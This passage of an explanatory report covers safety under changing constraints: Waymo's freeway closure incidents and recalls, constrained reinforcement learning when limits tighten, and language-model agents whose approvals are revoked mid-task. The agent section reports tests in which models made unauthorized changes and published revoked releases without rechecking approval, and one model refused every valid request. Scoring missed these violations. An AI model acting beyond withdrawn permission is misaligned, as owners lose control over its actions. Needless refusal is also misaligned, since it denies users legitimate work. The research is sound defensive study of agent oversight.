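| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed |
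| 10 November | A car tries to pass the traffic break on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | California bans driverless Waymo cars from its freeways |
| 18 November | Waymo suspends freeway service nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 vehicles |

Removing all freeways from a robotaxi's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it may drive, keeps it out of closed freeway lanes. This replaces a constraint that can change at any moment with one that stays fixed on the map. The planner can check the fixed constraint before departure, and the protection does not depend on the software recognising cones.

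A partial restriction, which keeps a car out of closed lanes but lets it use open ones, is much weaker because someone or something has to know which lanes are closed. That may work for planned closures with accurate schedules. For all other closures, the restriction depends on the same recognition that had already failed.

Waymo's update of 6 November was a partial restriction. Three days later, three cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four and a half days. At that rate, if the incidents were independent, the chance of at least one more within three days was roughly one in two. The Burlingame incident shows that cars could still enter closures after the update, but it does not prove that the update had no effect.

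Waymo had a similar problem with flooded roads. Geo News reports in *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) that an unoccupied car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio on 20 April. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to cross. By the end of that day, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim measure for a recall of about 3,800 vehicles. In May it still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News.

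California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and equipment were in the construction zones. It noted that the November incidents followed an earlier restriction and corrective action. Waymo responded that the incidents on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume freeway service. It described the two November recalls as standard steps in its approach to safety.

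Withdrawing completely from freeways is the right interim measure for freeway closures, given how often narrower measures failed. It also moves the cars to slower roads, where a mistake usually does less damage. But passengers lose the faster routes, and the withdrawal does not prevent mistakes around school buses or police directing traffic, because the cars still meet both on ordinary streets.

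The DMV requires evidence that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it will lift the ban. Waymo plans to continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, but ordinary test drives will provide this evidence slowly. If the test cars cover 1% of the fleet's October freeway distance each month, and nothing has improved, they would have an incident about once every 15 months, so a month without one would be little evidence of improvement. Waymo could learn more by setting up many different closures on a test track, especially layouts like those its cars misread, and by simulating cases in which avoiding another hazard could lead the planner to drive between the cones.

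As of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane recall, and Rivers described the removal of freeway trips as the interim measure.

### Waymo's crash statistics

In its own comparison across Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers, a difference of 841 crashes. This implies about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

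Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, according to a *Los Angeles Times* analysis of federal data reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. The number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries, which led to a separate federal investigation.

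These figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries in everyday driving, although an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. They show little about how the cars handle closures or school buses, because Waymo reports no collisions from the closed-lane incidents or the school bus fault, so those violations don't appear in its crash count. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and Waymo's Safety Board considered how often they do before deciding on the December recall.

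A low average can also hide a rare but severe risk. If a robotaxi hit a road crew, the number of injury crashes would rise only from about 185 to 186, however many workers it injured. Regulators therefore also need to know how many closures, stopped school buses and police signals the cars encounter, and how often they break the rules that apply. The same figures for human drivers would show whether robotaxis obey these rules better or worse than people do.

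## Reinforcement-learning agents whose safety limits change

Waymo could correct a wrongly ranked rule by changing the ranking, but an agent that has learned its behaviour may have no ranking to edit. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to pick an action in each state) to collect more reward. If someone tightens a safety limit, the agent usually has to learn how to comply, and it may break the new limit many times while it learns.

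### Limits on expected cost

Researchers usually model the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Each action brings a reward and a cost, and the agent looks for the policy that has the highest expected total reward while keeping the expected total cost within a limit d.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns points for deliveries, and each pass within a metre of a person counts as 1 towards the safety limit. An episode is one shift, and the expected total per shift must not exceed d = 10. No single close pass is forbidden, unlike entering the forbidden regions in the earlier cases. A policy that makes no close passes in 99% of shifts and 1,000 in the remaining 1% still satisfies the limit, because it averages 10 per shift.

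The usual way to enforce the limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward. The agent maximises reward minus L times cost, where the penalty weight L is the number of points it loses per close pass. Nobody knows the right weight in advance, so the agent updates it after each episode:

new L = L + s × (C − d), or zero if the result is negative

Here C is the episode's cost and s is a step size. The penalty for close passes rises when the robot exceeds its limit and falls when it stays below it.

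### The price of a tighter limit

Suppose the robot makes 10 close passes per shift at L = 1 and 5 at L = 3, with the number falling linearly in between. If the site manager cuts the limit from 10 to 5, the robot complies only once L has risen to 3.

Each shift changes L by s times the excess over the limit. As long as L stays positive, adding up the shifts gives

total excess = (final L − initial L)/s

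With s = 0.05, the total is (3 − 1)/0.05 = 40 close passes above the new limit. A larger step size reduces this number, but only up to a point:

| Step size | Total excess | Shifts until the excess is below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | Does not settle | Never |

At s = 0.8, L jumps back and forth between 1 and 5, and the robot alternates between shifts with 10 close passes and shifts with none. Even s = 0.4 is risky in practice because the number of close passes varies by chance. Five extra close passes on an unlucky shift would raise L by 2, as much as the whole adjustment requires. At s = 0.05, they would raise it by only 0.25.

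The table assumes that the robot immediately finds the best policy for each new weight. A neural network takes longer, so L keeps rising until the policy catches up. If L reaches 4 by then, the robot has made 60 more close passes than the limit allows. It then makes 20 fewer than allowed while L falls back to 3, so the formula still gives a net excess of 40.

After a quiet period, the robot makes more close passes before it adapts to a tighter limit. If the aisles are empty for a month, the robot stays below its limit even without a penalty, so L falls to zero. Reaching L = 3 from zero takes 60 close passes instead of 40.

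### Guarantees that depend on a budget of change

Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, prove performance guarantees for this kind of agent in a changing environment. They measure the change with a variation budget, which is the total change in rewards, costs and the effects of actions from one episode to the next. A second budget measures the total change in the best policy. The agent knows each episode's limit, and a tighter limit counts toward the second budget to the extent that it changes the best policy.

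Their algorithm updates a penalty weight and regularly restarts its estimates, so that old data do not mislead it for long. They bound its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy that meets each episode's limit, and its total violation. For a finite number of states and actions, both bounds grow in proportion to

M^(2/3) × B^(1/3)

where M is the number of episodes and B is the sum of the two budgets. If B stays fixed, the bound on the average violation per episode halves whenever the number of episodes grows eightfold. If the conditions switch abruptly now and then, B grows at most in proportion to the number of switches, so eight times as many switches at most double the bound. But if the manager changes the rules every month indefinitely, B grows as fast as M, and the bound on the average violation never shrinks.

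The result also requires that in every episode, some policy beats the limit by at least a known amount γ, called the slack. The best penalty weight is then at most H/γ, where H is the number of steps in an episode and the reward per step is at most 1. With 1,000 steps and a slack of 100, the weight never needs to exceed 10. If the slack is only 10, the weight may need to reach 100, and under the simple update rule the agent could accumulate ten times as much violation before the weight gets there. Ding and Lavaei also prove bounds for agents that do not know the slack but know how much will change in each stretch of episodes. For these agents, the violation bound grows at least as fast as M^(3/4).

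Wei and colleagues published related results in 2023 for model-free algorithms, which learn without building a model of their surroundings.

### When the changes are arbitrary

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved that no agent can always do as well as the best fixed strategy chosen in hindsight if conditions may change arbitrarily. Their proof uses a small game, retold here with a robot that drives fast or carefully in an aisle that is quiet or busy. The robot's average penalty must not exceed zero, and a negative penalty counts as credit.

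| | Quiet aisle | Busy aisle |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Reward 1, penalty −1 | Reward 1, penalty +1 |
| Careful | Reward 0, penalty −1 | Reward −1, penalty −1 |

If the aisle is busy half the time, a robot that always drives fast earns 1 per round with an average penalty of zero. But the robot doesn't know in advance how often the aisle will be busy. An opponent can exploit this by keeping the aisle busy until the robot has driven fast in no more than three quarters of all rounds, then keeping it quiet for just as long.

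Suppose the robot gives in after 100 rounds, having driven fast in 75 and carefully in 25, and then drives fast through 100 quiet rounds. Its average reward is 0.75, while driving fast throughout would have earned 1 without breaking the limit. The opponent can repeat this cycle forever, and Mannor and colleagues show that the robot's average reward is at most 7/8 at the end of every cycle. If the robot never gives in, the aisle stays busy and the average penalty stays above one half.

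The theorem shows that an agent complying with changing constraints must sometimes give up reward that, in hindsight, was available. It does not imply that violations are unavoidable, because the robot could satisfy the limit by always driving carefully. Mannor and colleagues also prove how much reward an agent can guarantee, which in this game is an average of 0.5 when the aisle is busy half the time.

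Later researchers mostly changed the standard of comparison. According to *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025), they now compare the agent with actions that satisfy the constraints in every round, rather than only on average. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) proposes an intermediate standard, in which the comparison actions must stay within the budget over any window of K rounds.

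Ding and Lavaei's result does not contradict the theorem because it uses a different benchmark, one that has to meet the limit in each episode separately. In the game, that benchmark involves driving fast in quiet rounds and choosing at random between fast and careful driving in busy ones. It earns 1 in quiet rounds and 0 in busy ones, an average of 0.5, which is exactly what an agent can guarantee.

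### Why a bound on total violation is not enough

Ding and Lavaei add up the violations over all episodes and let good episodes offset bad ones. They justify this with examples such as energy systems, where supply has to match demand only in the long run. For people near a robot, a shift under the limit does not make up for a shift over it. The robot that alternated between 10 close passes and none meets its limit of 5 on average but breaks it every second shift.

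A bound that grows more slowly than the number of episodes can also allow many violations. If all the other factors in the bound equaled 1, a million episodes could include 10,000 units of violation, and the bound would not show when they occur. According to the penalty-weight calculation, they would tend to cluster just after a change, when people, like the agent, have had the least time to adapt.

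*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) describes an agent that must satisfy an unknown constraint in each round with high probability. The agent estimates the constraint from its observations and chooses cautiously while it is uncertain. For linear constraints, the lost reward grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. But the method relies on past observations to tell which actions are safe, so if the constraint changes without notice, the agent could choose an action that is no longer permitted.

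### Giving the policy the current limit

The warehouse robot has to relearn because its policy doesn't take the limit into account. A designer can instead make the limit an input to the policy, alongside the robot's position and speed. During training in simulation, the limit varies from episode to episode, and the robot learns a suitable weight and behaviour for each value. The robot still makes its 40 excess close passes, but among simulated people. When the manager later cuts the limit from 10 to 5, the policy can respond with its next action.

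This works only if the robot has trained with limits in that range and receives the new value promptly. The surroundings must also resemble the simulation. If the aisles are more crowded than in training, a policy that made 5 close passes in simulation when given a limit of 5 may make 12.

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested how agents cope when the limit stays the same but other conditions change. In one simulation, a four-legged "ant" had to run as fast as possible without exceeding 2.62 m/s. After every million steps, the simulator removed two of the ant's legs or restored them. The table shows averages over five runs for five of the seven methods tested on the ant.

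| Method | Treatment of cost | Final reward | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3,282 | 9,181 |
| PPO-Lag | Learned penalty weight | 2,676 | 1,010 |
| CPO | Constraint on each policy update | 2,709 | 886 |
| CPPO-PID | Learned weight with a more elaborate update rule | 2,689 | 801 |
| Safe EWC | Fixed penalty weight | 2,690 | 312 |

Safe EWC, which Coursey and colleagues developed, adds a fixed penalty of 5 per unit of cost and discourages changes to parts of the network that mattered for earlier tasks. The penalty seems to account for most of the reduction in cost. With only the protection for earlier tasks, the total cost was 11,062, higher than for plain PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard learning algorithm.

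A fixed weight has an advantage in this test because it doesn't have to rise again after each change. But it doesn't depend on the limit, so Safe EWC would not respond if someone lowered the speed limit. Its caution also reduced its success rate on a harder benchmark, in which a robot arm had to close a drawer, push a button or turn off a tap without tipping a coffee mug. Safe EWC had less than a quarter of PPO's total cost, but it succeeded in only 14% of attempts, compared with 89% for PPO.

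Violations rose at the start of new tasks under every method, although the safety limit had not changed. CPO tipped the mug more often when it first switched to the button task, and again when it returned to that task. The agents had an easier problem than most deployed systems would, since they had information on when each change occurred.

### Checking each action against the remaining budget

A shield can enforce the current constraint before the policy has learned to satisfy it. Like the safety filters for drones, it checks each action the policy proposes and replaces those that break the constraint. A limit on a whole episode's cost doesn't determine which individual actions are acceptable, so the shield must first convert it into a limit for each step.

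*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left. Suppose the warehouse robot makes 1,000 decisions per shift under a limit of 10 close passes, and has made 4 close passes after 600 decisions. It has 6 close passes left for 400 decisions, so the shield permits only actions with an expected cost of at most 0.015, which is a 1.5% chance of a close pass. If the manager now cuts the limit to 5, only one close pass remains, and the threshold drops to 0.25% at the next decision. If the robot had already made 7 close passes, it would be over the new limit, so no action would pass the check and it would have to use its fall-back plan.

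The full system, LILAC+, lowers the threshold further when it predicts dense traffic, aggressive drivers or noisy sensors. It also adjusts constraints such as the minimum gap to other cars. Tomashevskiy tested it in a simulation of a car merging onto a motorway while traffic conditions change.

| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
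| Adaptive constraints | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints removed 97% of the violations but reduced the reward by a third. Adapting them removed two thirds of the remaining violations and reduced the reward by another 8%. Some of this gain could come from the constraints simply being stricter, since the main comparison includes no stricter fixed version. However, the car with adaptive constraints kept slightly less clearance than the one with fixed constraints, which suggests it was more selective about when to be cautious.

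The system reads the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator. A real car would have to infer them from its sensors, and a wrong estimate would give the shield the wrong constraint, as happened when Waymo's cars did not recognise closed lanes.

### Forecasting the next constraint

A shield based only on current conditions can leave the agent without a safe action when those conditions change. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a system that sets constraints in advance. The system estimates traffic conditions from recent experience, predicts later ones, and adds a region of uncertainty based on past forecasting errors. It accepts an action only if the predicted clearance is sufficient throughout that region.

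In the main test, the traffic conditions had a 70% chance of staying the same from one episode to the next. The collision rates are averages over two learning algorithms with three runs each.

| Safety layer | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 17.52% |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% |
| Adapted to conditions, no forecast | 2.74% |
| With a forecast | 2.03% |
| With a forecast and calibrated uncertainty | 0.21% |

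The forecast itself reduced the collision rate by only 0.7 percentage points. This is unsurprising, because no forecaster can predict the simulator's random switches. Allowing for uncertainty reduced the rate much more, presumably because the car prepared for several possible conditions instead of only the most likely one.

Much of the benefit is also unrelated to change, since the full system reduced collisions from 5.55% to 0.21% for one of the algorithms even when traffic conditions never changed. Conditions also stayed constant within each episode, so the test does not show how the car would cope with a constraint that changes while it is merging. Forecasting should help more with changes that follow a timetable, such as the hours when school buses run.

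### Restricting operation when change outpaces learning

An agent may know that conditions are about to change and still be unable to adapt in time. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes treating this as a separate safety problem. The system compares A, the size of the forecast change, with C, the size of change from which the agent has recovered in the past. If A is larger than C, a shield tightens its risk threshold by an amount proportional to A/C − 1.

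Suppose C = 0.4, A = 0.6, the normal threshold is 0.3 and the constant of proportionality is 0.2. The ratio is 1.5, so the threshold falls to 0.2. If no action meets the new threshold, the car falls back to a cautious manoeuvre. Waymo followed similar reasoning when it withdrew its cars from freeways until it had improved their software.

Tomashevskiy collects the changes after which the agent returned to a low violation rate, and sets C at a chosen percentile of their sizes. This ignores the changes from which the agent did not recover. Suppose the agent recovered from 90 of 100 small changes and 10 of 100 large ones. The 95th percentile of the 100 changes it recovered from is a large change, so the system would treat large changes as manageable even though the agent failed to recover from 90% of them. A designer could avoid this by measuring the recovery rate for each size of change.

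The experiment used the same merging task, with ten runs per method. One variant only adds a penalty during learning when the ratio exceeds 1, another only uses the shield, and the third does both. The table shows the share of time steps with a violation.

| Method | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.90% | 6.98% | 8.40% |
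| Penalty only | 5.60% | 5.98% | 4.15% |
| Shield only | 5.10% | 3.08% | 3.35% |
| Both | 4.40% | 4.02% | 5.35% |

The shield appears to reduce violations, but these results provide little evidence about recovery after a change. The traffic conditions had a 50% chance of switching at every step, so about 500 more switches occurred in the first 1,000 steps after any given switch. So the unprotected agent had almost the same violation rate in the early and late periods.

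The figures also conflict with the published definitions. The worst stretch of 1,000 steps cannot have a lower violation rate than the average stretch of the same length, but its rate is reported as lower for the penalty alone and for the shield alone. Tomashevskiy also does not fully report how well the cars performed their task, and a car that hardly moves could have few violations.

A more direct test would change the conditions once, hold them fixed for several thousand steps, and record how long the agent takes to return to its earlier violation rate. Repeating this with increasingly large changes would show whether C predicts when the agent fails to recover. The same test could also tighten the safety limit itself, which none of these 2026 experiments did separately.

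## Software agents whose permission is withdrawn during a task

The warehouse robot could exceed its limit in some shifts and still comply on average, but a single action without permission is a violation. Suppose a language-model agent reads at 10:00 that it may release a new version of a website. It edits the code, runs the tests and prepares the release. At 10:15 the owner notices a problem and revokes the approval. At 10:20 the agent publishes, and the publishing service reports success. Unless somebody tells the agent about the revocation or it checks the approval again, there is no limit on how long it may take to react.

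Similar faults have occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for faults in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code that the vendors have since fixed. In each case, the product did something that an approval did not cover. In five, something had changed after the approval, such as the content of an approved script. In the other twelve, the action did not match the approval even without a change. Thirteen of the advisories concern the same product, so the collection does not show how common these faults are.

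### The gap between checking and acting

Operating systems have had this time-of-check to time-of-use problem for decades, and in 1996 Bishop and Dilger published work on finding it in how programs access files. A classic remedy is to make the check and the use a single indivisible, or atomic, step. According to Lilienthal and Hong, language-model agents lack this protection because they check with one tool call, reason about the result, and then act with a second call.

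Lilienthal and Hong's benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, consists of 66 simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. In 56 of them, the agent relies on something it read earlier that could have changed in the meantime. They tried three defences, mainly with GPT-4o. They rewrote the user's request to discourage risky plans, monitored the agent for risky pairs of tool calls, and combined such pairs into one tool. Together, these reduced the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

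Rewriting the requests reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53, and the monitor recognised only 14% of the vulnerable sequences that the agent planned. Since 14% of 55 is also about eight, the 12% figure may include only the vulnerabilities that the monitor recognised.

With all three defences in place, the average gap between the two tool calls fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. If changes arrive at random times, each is about 22 times less likely to fall in the gap. But the gap remains, and fusing two calls does not help an agent that read its approval twenty minutes earlier.

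The service that carries out the action can eliminate the gap between checking permission and acting. It locks the approval record, checks it, makes the change and releases the lock. A revocation therefore either takes effect before the check and blocks the change, or waits until the change is finished. Santos-Grueiro tested this with a withdrawal that arrived between the check and the write. The withdrawal waited when the lock was used, but without the lock the write went ahead after permission had been withdrawn. Unlike the robot at the slamming door, which could not hold the door open while it passed through, the service can keep the permission from changing while it acts, so it needs no bound on how suddenly permissions change.

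### Five things that must hold together

Santos-Grueiro calls this approach commit-time authorization. When an action takes effect, at least one complete and current justification must exist for exactly that action. A justification has up to five parts, depending on what the policy requires. The table applies them to the website release.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Live grant | The owner's approval is still in force |
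| Current premises | The website is still at the version the owner reviewed |
| Ready dependencies | The required tests have finished |
| Binding to the exact effect | The approval covers this code and this target |
| Eligible path | Nobody has cancelled the branch of work that is publishing the release |

A program called CommitGate checks the available justifications for a request and rejects it if none is complete. An approval may still change before the request reaches the service, so the service checks again in the same atomic step that makes the requested change. If one approval has lapsed but another fully covers the action, the action goes ahead.

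The parts must also belong to the same approval. For example, approval 3 covers a change to version 7 of a ticket in an office system. The ticket then moves to version 8, and approval 4 covers the change at that version. Later, approval 4 is no longer in force. A service that checks each part separately finds a live grant from approval 3 and a correct statement from approval 4 that the ticket is at version 8. Both are genuine and current, but no live approval covers the change at version 8.

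Suppose the approved action is to pay the refund requested on the ticket, and version 8 raised the amount from $50 to $500. The combined evidence would let the agent pay $500 although the only live approval was for $50. To prevent this, each piece of evidence carries its justification's identifier, and CommitGate accepts only sets with matching identifiers. In a constructed test, CommitGate made the change without this rule and refused with it. None of the 17 advisories involves such mixed evidence, so it may be rare in practice.

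### When another service keeps the approvals

A service can lock only the records it controls. If one service stores the tickets and another the approvals, locking the ticket does not stop the approval from changing. Santos-Grueiro compared five ways of handling this in 300 test requests. The table shows what happened when the approval changed before or after the last check that preceded the write.

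| Method | Changed before the check | Changed after the check |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Unauthorized write | Unauthorized write |
| Atomic check of the ticket version only | Unauthorized write | Unauthorized write |
| Agent's software rereads both services | Refused | Unauthorized write |
| Reread in stages, without a lock | Refused | Unauthorized write |
| CommitGate with a reservation | Refused | Refused |

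All five methods allowed the write when the approval was unchanged or a new one had replaced it.

A reservation is a short-lived permit that the approval service issues for one specific write. The ticket service uses it up in the same step as the write, so nobody can use it twice. A revocation before the permit is issued blocks the write, but a later one may have no effect until the permit expires. If permits last one second and each service's clock is within a millisecond of the correct time, the write can happen at most 1.002 seconds after the permit was issued. An owner who revokes an approval therefore knows that no write can use an outstanding permit more than about a second later, just as a maximum walking speed limits how far a pedestrian can move in a given time.

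Shorter permits make revocation take effect sooner, but more of them expire before the agent can use them. With sixteen parallel workers writing to separate targets on one cloud machine, 95.5% of writes succeeded when permits lasted 100 milliseconds, and all succeeded when permits lasted one second. When all sixteen wrote to the same target, only one in sixteen succeeded, and longer permits could not help, because the first write changed the target's version and the other permits applied only to the old one.

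The checks add little delay. CommitGate's check took on average 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a simpler program that applied the same policy, and the full sequence of checking, reserving and writing took about 47 to 57 milliseconds. By comparison, an agent's model may need many seconds for each response. Pan and colleagues timed one at about 19 seconds.

### What models do when approval changes

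Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice such changes themselves by giving five models 18 tasks on local services. The instructions permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During each task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed another fact that the permission depended on. The agent received either no signal, a factual notice, or a tool for checking the current status. Each condition had 36 runs. The table shows in how many of them the agent completed the task by making an unauthorized change.

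| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Fable's figures have smaller totals because its provider's safety system refused some of the requests.

GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool after permission was withdrawn in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorized completions fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet used it in only 12 runs, and Qwen never did. A status tool therefore helps only if the agent uses it. The results suggest that GPT, Fable and Sonnet follow the rule when notified that something has changed, so their failures without a signal mostly reflect missing information. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, it had sent its change together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive.

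In 14 of the 36 runs, the agents could have used their ordinary tools to discover that permission had been withdrawn, even without a signal. They often did not check again, and GPT made an unauthorized change in 8 of these runs and Gemma in 13.

Models can also be too cautious. In a separate test, GPT went ahead in only 4 of 215 cases that carried an explicit warning that a record was out of date, while Qwen went ahead in 207. But GPT also refused all 54 valid requests, because it would not proceed without rechecking them and the test did not allow that.

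Sometimes the model has no chance to react to a change. LangChain, a framework for building agents, can pause an agent until a person approves its next action. The person sees the state at the time of the request, and once they approve, the agent acts without checking the state again. In tests where the state changed in between, all 28 unauthorized writes went through. In matching runs, an added program rechecked the approval just before each write and refused all 28.

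An agent can invalidate its own approval. In one case, all five models sent two writes together, both approved for version 7 of a ticket. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, which invalidated the second write's approval. LangChain carried out the second write anyway, while the protected version refused it.

### Twelve revoked releases

In two longer tasks, agents had to fix a bug and publish the result. They ran on OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. After the agent had read the approval to publish, the owner revoked it without telling the agent. GPT, Fable and Sonnet each attempted both tasks twice, for twelve runs per condition. When the publishing service checked only that the code and target were consistent, all twelve releases went through despite the revoked approval.

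With Santos-Grueiro's check, no agent completed the release after the owner withdrew approval. In eleven runs the agents published to a test site for which they had separate approval, and in one the agent stopped. When the owner left the approval in force, all twelve releases succeeded. The instructions named a command for checking the approval's status, but in the silent runs no agent used it before first trying to publish. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing even when they had approval, so we can learn little about revocation from their results.

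The protected service was certain to have no unauthorized releases, because it applied the same rule as the evaluation. The more informative results are that it blocked no valid release and that the agents usually found a permitted alternative. All the code that these three models published passed its tests, including the twelve unauthorized releases, so an operator who judged the agents by the quality of their code would have missed the violations. Similarly, in three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, the official scoring gave full credit for every change made after a revocation.

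### What the proofs assume and leave out

The central result is that every recorded write has a complete, valid justification when it takes effect, however often approvals and other facts change. Santos-Grueiro proves this with Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Like the proof for the ground robot, this proof covers every run of a model and depends on the model's assumptions.

The most important assumption is that every protected write passes through the service that checks it. If an agent can make the same change another way, such as with an old database password, the check does not prevent it. The proofs also require the check and the write to be atomic, and reservations require clocks that agree within a known limit. The result about mixed evidence also assumes that the issuers are honest and never reuse an identifier. The two prototypes with separate approval services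 do not meet all the conditions for that result, so it does not apply to them.

The proofs do not show that the actual programs behave like the model. They also do not cover crash recovery, changes to the policy, or loss of the record of used permits. If a crash erased that record, a service might accept a used permit again.

The policy must also list every fact the approval depends on. Suppose an owner approves the website release on the understanding that it will happen at night, but the policy covers only the code and the target. The service could then publish at noon, and every check would pass. The same problem occurs when a car's map omits a closed lane.

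Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe another way a policy can become incomplete. A tool may start sending data to an outside company while its name and inputs stay the same. The old permission still appears to fit, although nobody agreed to the new disclosure. They suggest recording each tool's possible effects and comparing the records whenever the tool changes.

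A policy that lists too much causes needless refusals. In some of Santos-Grueiro's tests, each approval applied to the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read invalidated the approval.

### Cancelling only what a revised instruction affects

Users often change part of an instruction and want the rest to stay the same. Suppose a user asks an agent to book flights for two passengers, A and B, at no more than $100 each, and then changes B's travel date. If the agent keeps all its old permissions, it may book B's flight for the old date, but if it discards them all, it has to ask about A again needlessly.

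*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents the permissions as a network of records, each pointing to the ones it depends on. Some records contain what the user has authorized, others contain facts such as the current fare, and the rest follow from these. When B's date changes, the system cancels that date and the flight chosen for it, but leaves A's booking alone. If B's new flight costs $120, the system asks the user only whether to raise B's limit.

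Some consequences need separate approval. If the user pays a $348 fare with a nonrefundable $500 certificate, they lose $152. The system asks them to confirm that loss even if they have already agreed to pay with the certificate. If an action breaks a company rule that the user cannot waive, the system blocks it without asking.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with three models on 164 simulated airline and retail tasks, for a total of 492 runs. The number of runs with an unsafe change fell from 75 to 8 with the method, and to between 41 and 45 with three earlier safeguards. The share of completed tasks stayed the same or rose in five of the six combinations of model and task type. Two language models read the runs to judge safety, and a person settled disagreements.

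A second test, ClosureBench, changed permissions or facts just before recorded actions and limited how many missing items the user could supply. With a limit of four, the graph led to a safe and correct outcome in 91.7% of cases. A system that reused old approvals acted unsafely in 702 cases, while one that asked for everything again never completed an action. The limit favours the graph somewhat, because each item counts separately, whereas a real user might answer several questions in one message.

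The method depends on developers specifying the links between records correctly. If they forget that a hotel booking depends on the flight date, the old booking stays authorized when the date changes. The system rechecks its records just before it acts, but it can only account for changes it has received. The service therefore still needs its own check at commit to catch revocations that have not yet reached the system.

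### Work that is already under way

Revoking an agent's permission does not necessarily stop the work it has started. The agent may have placed a job in another company's queue or passed part of the task to a second agent. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which the controller receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's credential and sees the agent's program exit. A remote worker can still carry out the queued job, because none of these steps has reached it.

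One proposal is for every service involved to start refusing work under the old permission and account for all the jobs it had already accepted. The controller only reports that the work has stopped if these accounts are complete and match. If a service does not answer, the result is "indeterminate", however long the controller has waited. A worker that also has permission from somebody else may continue under that permission.

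In a small test without real outside services, a scheduled job still took effect in the two runs that only cancelled the task and in one run that revoked the permission centrally without telling the service. The job did not take effect when the service itself refused work under the old permission. Zhu and Wang do not claim to undo actions completed before the services began refusing such work.

The effect of revoking permission depends on how far the action has progressed. Zhou and Zhang point out that revocation can prevent future reading of a document but cannot recall a copy that a recipient already has. A refund may compensate for an unauthorized purchase, but there is no comparable remedy for a disclosed secret.

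If a purchase request times out, revoking the agent's permission can prevent a second attempt, but the first may already have succeeded. Until the shop confirms the outcome, the agent should treat the money as possibly spent. Shops can often recognise a repeated request by its identifier, but a language model may rephrase the order or try another shop, so the second attempt no longer looks like a repeat.

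A refusal can also leave work half done. Suppose an agent updating a website has to convert the customer database to a new format and then replace the program that reads it. If the owner revokes the approval between these steps, the service correctly refuses the second one. The old program cannot read the converted database, so the website stops working. Every step complied with the rules at the time, but the result is worse than if the agent had finished or had never started.

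If both steps can take effect together, a revocation cannot fall between them. Otherwise, the agent could reserve permission for both before it starts, but the owner could not then stop the second step until the reservation expired. The owner could also approve a fallback in advance, such as restoring the old database. That approval must remain valid after permission for the release is revoked, or the service will block the restoration too.

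## Language-model agents whose written rules are changed

An approval is either in force or not, so a service can look it up when an agent acts. A written policy is harder to check because somebody has to interpret it. Suppose an airline's agent follows a rule that lets customers cancel for a full refund within 48 hours of booking, and the airline cuts the period to 24 hours. The forbidden region now includes a full refund for somebody who booked 30 hours ago. The airline can replace the rule in the agent's prompt (the instructions the model receives with each conversation) in seconds. But the old rule can remain in the model's trained behavior, its stored memories and the summaries it writes for later use.

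### When the new text takes effect

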